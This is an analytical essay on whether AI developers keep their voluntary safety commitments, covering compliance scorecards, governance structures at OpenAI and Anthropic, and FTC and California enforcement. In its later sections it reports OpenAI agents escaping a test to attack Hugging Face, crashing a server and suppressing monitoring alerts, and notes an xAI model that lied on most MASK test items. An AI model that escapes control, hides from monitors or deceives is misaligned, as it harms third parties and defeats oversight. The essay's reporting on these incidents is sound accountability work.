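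Principles can be even harder to rewrite when an outsider must consent. When embryo research reached the 14-day limit, the scientists' own society loosened its guidelines, but only Parliament could change British law. When Anthropic launched its policy in 2023, it said its board would have to approve any changes after consultations. The current version requires the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but gives the trust no veto. The trust therefore has more formal power over who reviews a Risk Report than over whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises. But an outsider with a veto may also block a sensible change, or approve a bad one to stay on good terms with the company.

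Published reasons are easier to obtain and easier to manipulate. Anthropic keeps a change log, publishes marked-up copies of several versions, and devoted a section of its *Risk Report* (2026) to recent amendments. Outsiders can therefore notice when two clarifications of a threshold both make it harder to reach. But they cannot check all the evidence. The November determination rested partly on forecasts for future models, and METR lists such forecasts among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

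A company's reasons for weakening a principle are more informative if it wrote them down before it needed them. Anthropic's old policy had a footnote describing when the company might lower its safeguards and what it would do in return. If Anthropic had waited and used that clause, outsiders could have asked which rival had crossed which threshold, and with what safeguards. Williams and Freund are probably right that Anthropic would then have been tempted to understate its own contribution to the danger, but it would have had to defend that claim about a particular model. Anthropic instead replaced the whole policy in advance, so it only had to argue that the circumstances in the footnote were likely to arise.

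## Measuring whether companies keep their promises

A company that leaves its promises in place may still fail to carry them out. Researchers have tried to measure this by scoring companies. They split each promise into small yes-or-no indicators, search for public evidence on each one, code it as 1 or 0, and average the results. A score of 70% therefore depends on how the researchers divided up the promise and what they accepted as proof.

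### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

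*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators because it covers "empowering trust and safety teams", safety research, privacy and protecting children. To earn the point for its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

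The researchers looked only at what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and safety policies. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the paper's average rate, would have agreed about half the time. So 76% is moderate agreement, and a different pair of scorers would probably have produced somewhat different results.

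The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI beat Anthropic by only one indicator, and the two scorers disagreed often enough that the order at the top means little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for those disagreements to explain.

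Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores.) Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

This weakness barely affects the overall score, because only three of the 30 indicators concern model weights, while seven concern public reporting. A company could leave its weights unprotected, meet every other indicator and still score 90%. Someone who thinks a stolen model could cause a catastrophe would want those three indicators to count for much more.

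### Disclosure and conduct

The score treats undisclosed compliance as failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments promised public reports. A company with excellent security might say nothing about it because the details would help a thief. The rule does treat every company alike, and a company that thinks its score is unfair can publish more. But the 17% score measures what companies have disclosed about their security, and their actual security may be better.

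Scores can also be too high, because a company can describe a practice that it carries out badly. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming. The researchers excluded press reports, so they could not consider one that said OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week. They also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

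Companies could earn some points without giving anything up. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies received full marks even though they made no models that produced either. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models could do, which companies also do to advertise them. A score that averages such points with harder ones is a poor measure of how companies act in conflict cases.

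The score also does not show what companies would have done without the pledge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Two extra months can hardly explain a gap that large. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Suppose a company satisfied 25 of 30 indicators in 2024 but had already satisfied 22 of them before it signed. It would score 83.3%, but the pledge could account for at most three of those indicators. Scoring the same companies for June 2023 would have helped to separate existing practices from changes made after signing.

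Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report on each commitment after, say, six months. These reports would solve part of the disclosure problem. To address whether a commitment changed a company's behavior, the company would also have to say what it was doing before it signed, and someone would have to check that account.

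### The Deep Think dispute

Scorers can read the same documents and still disagree about what a company promised. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google promises a risk assessment when it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it promises another if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google runs the tests used to decide whether an increase is material.

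On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published Deep Think's results in mathematics, physics and other subjects but no new safety results. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked why.

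Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's side of the dispute. It reports that a Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. Google had published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The spokesperson later added that the company's additional safety evaluations had confirmed that Deep Think was safe to launch.

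A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Deep Think turned out to be a way of running this newer model. Google still maintained that its framework had not strictly required a new assessment.

The critics' reading is the more natural one. A rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% is "material" in any ordinary sense, and the revelation about Gemini 3.1 Pro badly weakened Google's first answer. But in the sentence about later versions, Google promises an assessment and does not mention publishing it. If Google completed its extra evaluations before the launch, it may have kept the literal promise, even though outsiders cannot confirm it.

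Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered a different defence while people still thought that Deep Think ran on the older model. He argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power a user applies to each question, so anyone willing to use enough could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He concluded that companies should test what a model can do with a large amount of computing power when they first release it. Mowshowitz replied that if Google's method was no better than what users could build themselves, the company should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way from the start, and if it was better, Deep Think needed its own tests.

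One scorer could therefore record the promise as broken, another as kept, and a third as not applicable. In later safety reports, Google found that Deep Think was no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for the extra cost of running it. This is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't settle whether Google owed the public an assessment at launch. Google has since revised the framework, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as clearer about when the company reassesses a model.

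Exact numbers narrow such disputes but don't end them, because a company can still dispute which models a rule covers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not cover a model designed for coding.

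### Election promises, chatbots and report cards

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord in Munich. They made eight commitments to combat deceptive AI-generated content about elections, including to detect it, label it and be open with the public about their efforts. A year later, the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy organisation, reviewed what the companies had reported.

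The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used three sources: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates on the accord's website, and replies to the center's own request. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the center. Across the three sources, the reporting companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Silence is stronger evidence here than in the White House case because these companies had promised transparency.

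The center placed each commitment in one of three categories: met, partly met, and unreported or without progress. It gave each company its best rating from the three rounds and accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so the ratings are generous. Google supported its claims with details such as a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, whereas X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert". The center could see that Google's answer was more specific, but not whether either company's work had protected an election.

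The Brennan Center handled irrelevant promises better than Wang and colleagues did. It marked them as not applicable, so the chip designer ARM, for example, did not need a policy on deceptive posts. Suppose four of eight promises do not apply to a company, and it keeps two of the other four. The company would score 75% if the scorer counted the irrelevant promises as kept, but 50% if the scorer left them out.

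*Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) compared companies' talk of responsible AI with their websites, their technical documents and the answers of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It found significant gaps between rhetoric and practice. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports that terms related to responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words, or one in 25,000, in technical documents from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. None of the four companies' websites identified who was accountable for harm caused by a chatbot.

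The finding about accountability is useful, but the word count is poor evidence of what companies do. An engineer can describe a test for racial bias in detail without writing "responsible AI", and a company can use the phrase throughout a report without running any tests. The researchers also asked the chatbots about fairness and democratic values, and got vague or evasive answers. A chatbot is an unreliable source of information about its own training, so these answers do not show what its developers did. xAI and DeepSeek did not mention responsible AI on their websites, which may be a fault but is hardly a failure to follow principles stated there.

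The widest of these reviews is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best.

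The grades run from F, worth zero, to A+, worth 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, and Meta scored 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud followed with 0.88 and 0.87. The other three, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33), failed. No company scored above a D+ on its plans to prevent a catastrophe from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

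Expert judgment can capture what a yes-or-no indicator misses, such as whether a safety test was any good, but it is harder to reproduce. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

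The Index has one large advantage over a compliance score. A company that deletes a promise to pause can no longer break it, so a score based on its current text might rise. The Future of Life Institute instead asked its experts to judge companies against absolute standards. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their pledges to pause. But a low grade may mean that a company broke a promise, never made one, or disagrees with the experts about what safety requires.

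| Review | What it scored | Evidence | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 indicators | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | Average of 53.3%; range from 13.3% to 83.3% | Counts missing disclosure as failure |
| Brennan Center | 27 companies on eight commitments | Companies' reports in three rounds | Reports addressed 66.4% of commitments on average | Nobody checked the companies' claims |
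| Moreno and Aaronson | Four chatbots and their developers | Websites, technical documents and chatbots' answers | Terms for responsible AI were 0.004% of words in three companies' documents | Word counts say little about conduct |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies on 37 indicators | Public evidence and a survey, up to June 2026 | Grades from 2.66 down to 0.33, on a scale that ends at 4.3 | Mixes broken promises with promises never made |

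### Responsible Care

A study of the chemical industry compared companies that had made a promise with companies that had not, which none of these reviews could do. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. Members had to take part, but the early programme had no outside inspection or formal penalties.

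King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because federal law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners were members. The sample covered about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those of similarly sized plants in the same line of business.

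Companies that joined Responsible Care had polluted more than others in their sectors, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Someone who looked only at members could easily have missed this. If members cut their emissions from 100 to 80 while non-members cut theirs from 100 to 70, the association could truthfully announce a 20% reduction even though its members had improved less than non-members.

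Members and non-members differed in ways that are hard to measure, so this result does not prove that the programme slowed anyone down. Non-members may also have copied the members' methods, which would hide some of the benefit. But a dirty plant often has more cheap ways to cut pollution than a clean one, so the members' poor starting position is a weak excuse. One plausible explanation for the result is that membership gave companies a better reputation whether or not they improved.

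In a 2013 article, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Yet in a companion study they found that participation substantially reduced accidents. The two results are compatible because companies have a stronger interest in preventing accidents than in reducing routine pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

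In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Economists including Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna have since compared members' emissions and accidents under the stricter rules with those of non-members. There is still little evidence that certification reduced either. The auditors check that a company has procedures for controlling pollution, which is easier than confirming that those procedures reduced it.

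Nobody can yet run a study like King and Lenox's on AI companies, because there is no long record of harms that both signatories and non-signatories had to report. The nearest comparison is in the *AI Safety Index*, where the top four companies had all signed the 2023 White House commitments and the other five had not. The promises may have improved the signatories' conduct, but companies that already took safety seriously may have been more willing to sign, and the White House was unlikely to ask Chinese companies. In the chemical industry the dirtier companies joined, so it is hard to predict whether differences in who signs will make signatories look better or worse.

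## Binding a company through its charter, owners and board

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite most of their safety policies at any time. Both have also written their missions into their legal structure, and changing that may require someone else's consent.

A company's legal charter, or certificate of incorporation, creates the company and sets out its shareholders' rights. (OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of principles, not a legal charter.) Writing a purpose into the legal charter does little by itself. Directors make the major decisions, so the purpose's effect depends largely on who can appoint and remove them. Directors owe legal duties, but only certain people can sue over a breach, and a duty that nobody can enforce in court is not much stronger than a published principle. The purpose will also be short-lived if the people who lose money because of it can vote to delete it.

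### The public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary company have limited freedom to put a mission ahead of profit. Craigslist, the classified advertising website, charged for very few of its listings, and its two main shareholders, founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. In 2008, after eBay, a minority shareholder, launched a competing site in the United States, they adopted a takeover defence to protect this approach. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down the defence, ruling that directors of a for-profit company may not defend a policy that openly refuses to maximise the company's value for shareholders.

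Since 2013 Delaware has offered an alternative, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025.

The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. They meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Suppose two boards each have a model that has failed a safety test. Both read the results and discuss the revenue they would lose by waiting, then one delays the model and the other launches it. Both have probably obeyed the law. The law therefore protects directors who give up profit for the mission,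 but seldom requires them to do so. In Dworkin's terms, the public benefit has weight but is not a rule.

The people a product harms cannot sue directors for striking the wrong balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% would be about $17 billion. If OpenAI listed its shares at that value, the minimum stake would fall to $2 million. But most shareholders gain when a company favours profit, so few have a reason to sue.

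Shareholders can also vote to end the company's public benefit status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds majority, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law and had dropped that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

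OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control. Investors could not elect directors, and the directors' duty was to the mission. On paper, this structure protected the mission far better than a public benefit corporation does.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no details. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. Within three days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's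 dismissal put that deal at risk. The board agreed to reinstate him on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him stepped down.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay without him. This is strong evidence that a board's power depends on the company's staff, but weaker evidence about what happens when a board puts safety first. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are largely consistent, since directors who cannot believe their chief executive cannot oversee safety. But employees heard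 none of this in November 2023, so the board had given them no reason to support its decision.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the state's account of what followed. Delaware law makes the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change its plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

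The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out his conditions. The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or to create other shares that can vote on directors. The agreement with the state also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes the old promise to help a rival close to AGI.

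The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance such interests against its mission. The condition suspends this balancing and comes close to Raz's exclusionary reason, because it bars directors from considering certain reasons.

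A director could still argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for research and keeps a careful developer ahead of careless ones. The condition excludes concern for shareholders' returns but not this argument, and someone reading the minutes might struggle to tell the two apart. The condition also depends on which issues count as safety and security. A failed test for biological weapons surely counts, but a military contract or the speed of training might not. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly described how it decides which issues count.

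OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. Unlike the board committees in the White House Accord, it can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said there had been no pushback.

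Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's structure affects its launches, because he gave it under oath and the committee's members do not run the business. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and two short delays to unimportant models would do OpenAI almost no harm.

The committee also seems to have few resources. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had staff of its own, and its members are part-time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its hacking tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about these warnings.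 The committee's remit covers development as well as releases, but its power to halt a release would not have helped because the model was still being tested.

Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board when Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in early September. The same people would therefore decide, on behalf of the foundation, whether to approve a change they had proposed on behalf of the company. They could even give up the Class N shares. The memorandum required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI had not yet named that director in September. The two directors it had added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

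Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be more independent. A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, citing the 1990s conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which endowed two large foundations. Such a charity would have been free of OpenAI's directors, but it might have had no power over the company's models.

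### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded and donated to OpenAI, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted $150 billion, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

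On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Although OpenAI won the case, no court has approved what it did. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop if they found the claims late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

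Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Ordinarily he could not do so yet, because his antitrust claims in the same case were still undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, written after 10 August, reports that she had not done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his stated intention to appeal. The trial in its headline, set for March 2027 in Texas, is a separate antitrust case.

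The ruling shows that it can be hard to time a private lawsuit to enforce a mission. If a donor sues at the first sign of change, a court may find that the charity has lost nothing yet, but a donor who waits may miss the deadline. OpenAI changed gradually, through a subsidiary in 2019, a series of deals with Microsoft and then the restructuring. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier.

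It was also unclear whether Musk was entitled to sue. He said he was because OpenAI had "solicited" his donations, and the two sides were still disputing this in filings during the trial, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). California's attorney general is entitled to sue, and state law gives the office ten years to bring a charitable trust case.

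### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which was never a charity, announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a body of outsiders who own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. It started with one seat out of five, and the plan was for it to elect a majority within four years.

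Anthropic called its trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains seats. The company did not publish the percentages when it announced the trust, although the trust's independence depends on them. For example, if the founders held 20% of the votes and outside investors held the other 80%, the investors could override the trust on their own at a 75% threshold but would need some of the founders to join them at 85%.

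The trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024 and its second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. Both knew how to run a technology company, but neither had made a career in AI safety. They may still guard the mission well, because a director who understands the business may be better at questioning its managers. There is no public record of the trust or its appointees overruling management for the sake of safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the trustees did not publicly object. Anthropic must consult the trust on the safety policy, but the trust cannot veto it, so the trust's main power is to choose different directors.

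Since Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue over the duty to balance, and investors can sue if the prospectus misdescribed how the company is governed. The listing may also make the trust harder to override, because if the threshold counts all voting shares, a small investor who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes to keep the trust.

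However, the new shareholders may care less about the mission than the early ones did. The share price will also show within minutes what each delay costs, including to employees who own stock. OpenAI faces similar questions because it reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

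### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sought this kind of protection after selling the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never publicly named the members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks, and DeepMind had told its staff so in April. Two years later, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

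DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could have refused to sell without a binding structure. By 2021 Google had paid for years of DeepMind's losses, and in 2019 it had written off £1.1 billion of the company's debt. The founders were asking Google to give up control of a company it already owned, and they still needed Google's money and computers. Anthropic, by contrast, created its trust while it was independent and investors were competing to fund it.

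### When staff, investors and suppliers can leave

These cases support a sceptical view of corporate structure. A board can forbid a launch, but it cannot compel engineers to stay, investors to put in more money or suppliers to provide more chips. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, with no voting rights or board seat. But Google and Amazon supplied much of the computing power Anthropic needed, which may give them influence that the charter does not mention.

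How far this undermines a board depends on what the board is trying to do. OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to resign in 2023 because Microsoft had the chips and a licence to the technology, and they were almost unanimous because the board had dismissed a popular leader without explaining why. Few engineers would resign over a one-month delay to a model that had failed a published test. Kolter says his committee requested two delays and met no resistance, which is consistent with this. Formal control may therefore hold only when the sacrifice is modest, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties. If so, a mission is least secure when a safety decision threatens the company's survival.

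A company could prepare for such a decision by, for example, keeping enough cash to survive a long pause or negotiating contracts with its computing suppliers that let it postpone payments during one. It would have to do this early, because suppliers and lenders will offer worse terms once a pause looks likely.

The best reply to the sceptics is that legal duties remain when people leave. An attorney general could still sue OpenAI even if 700 engineers moved to Microsoft. There is also good evidence that public officials changed what OpenAI did, because its first restructuring plan shows what it would have preferred and the final one left the nonprofit in control. Few promises in AI can be compared with such a clear record of what the company would otherwise have done.

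The memorandum gives California several ways to monitor the company and the foundation. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the notice requirement does not give the state a veto, the memorandum sets no fines, and it would be hard to prove that a director had privately considered the share price.

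Companies can also threaten to leave a state. OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' other duties, and the preamble emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. An attorney general who wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to take it to court.

Anthropic never held charitable assets, so no attorney general represents the people it is meant to benefit. If the trustees failed to defend the company's mission, only shareholders could sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance it against profit.

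## Turning voluntary promises into legal duties

Shareholders can rarely sue over a company's mission, but public officials can use other laws against any AI developer, whatever its charter says. Under American consumer law, they can penalize a business that misleads its customers, even about a promise it made voluntarily. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The European Union sets many of the developers' duties directly in law.

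### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) restated its definition of deception in a July 2026 proposal on AI. As the law firm Reed Smith summarises it, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect what customers buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

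Suppose a company tells hospitals that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, then sells them an untested one. The FTC could nearly prove deception with the sales brochure and the release records. It would have a much weaker case against a company that claimed to be "the most responsible AI company", because American law treats such boasts as puffery that no reasonable customer relies on. "We will aim to test every model" falls between the two, because the FTC would need internal documents to show that the company had no plan to try.

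Promises are also harder to enforce than claims about current practice. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later publicly withdrew the promise has probably not deceived its customers. But the FTC has sometimes acted against policy changes. In 2004, it charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with applying a new privacy policy to customer data collected under the old one. Those customers could not take their data back, whereas a Claude subscriber who valued Anthropic's promise to pause can cancel. Employees probably gave up the most because of that promise, but Section 5 protects consumers.

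The usual remedy is a settlement that forbids further misstatements, often for 20 years, and may require regular outside assessments. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. A company risks heavy fines if it breaks the settlement. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A first FTC case against an AI developer might therefore cost the company little money initially but turn its voluntary promise into a legal order that it could not rewrite.

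The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC began looking into AI developers before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC needs the marketing materials to compare what the companies claimed with what they did. It had asked OpenAI for similar public statements in 2023, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and no public charge against the company followed.

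These demands are more serious than a general industry study. The FTC uses them to investigate whether particular conduct was unfair or deceptive, as The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. But it had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

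The FTC could also bring a case over an unfair practice without finding a broken promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. This view makes it harder for a developer to blame its agents for a hack, but the FTC would still have to show that consumers were hurt.

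### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November he sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it, although his 2025 agreement with them had stressed the jobs the company brings to the state. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that the company instead removed safeguards during testing, broke its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

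Assurances about monitoring are a good basis for a deception case because they describe a company's current practices, which can be checked against its logs. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The disclosure helps Bonta, though finding a weakness in October does not prove that OpenAI knew its earlier statements were wrong. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

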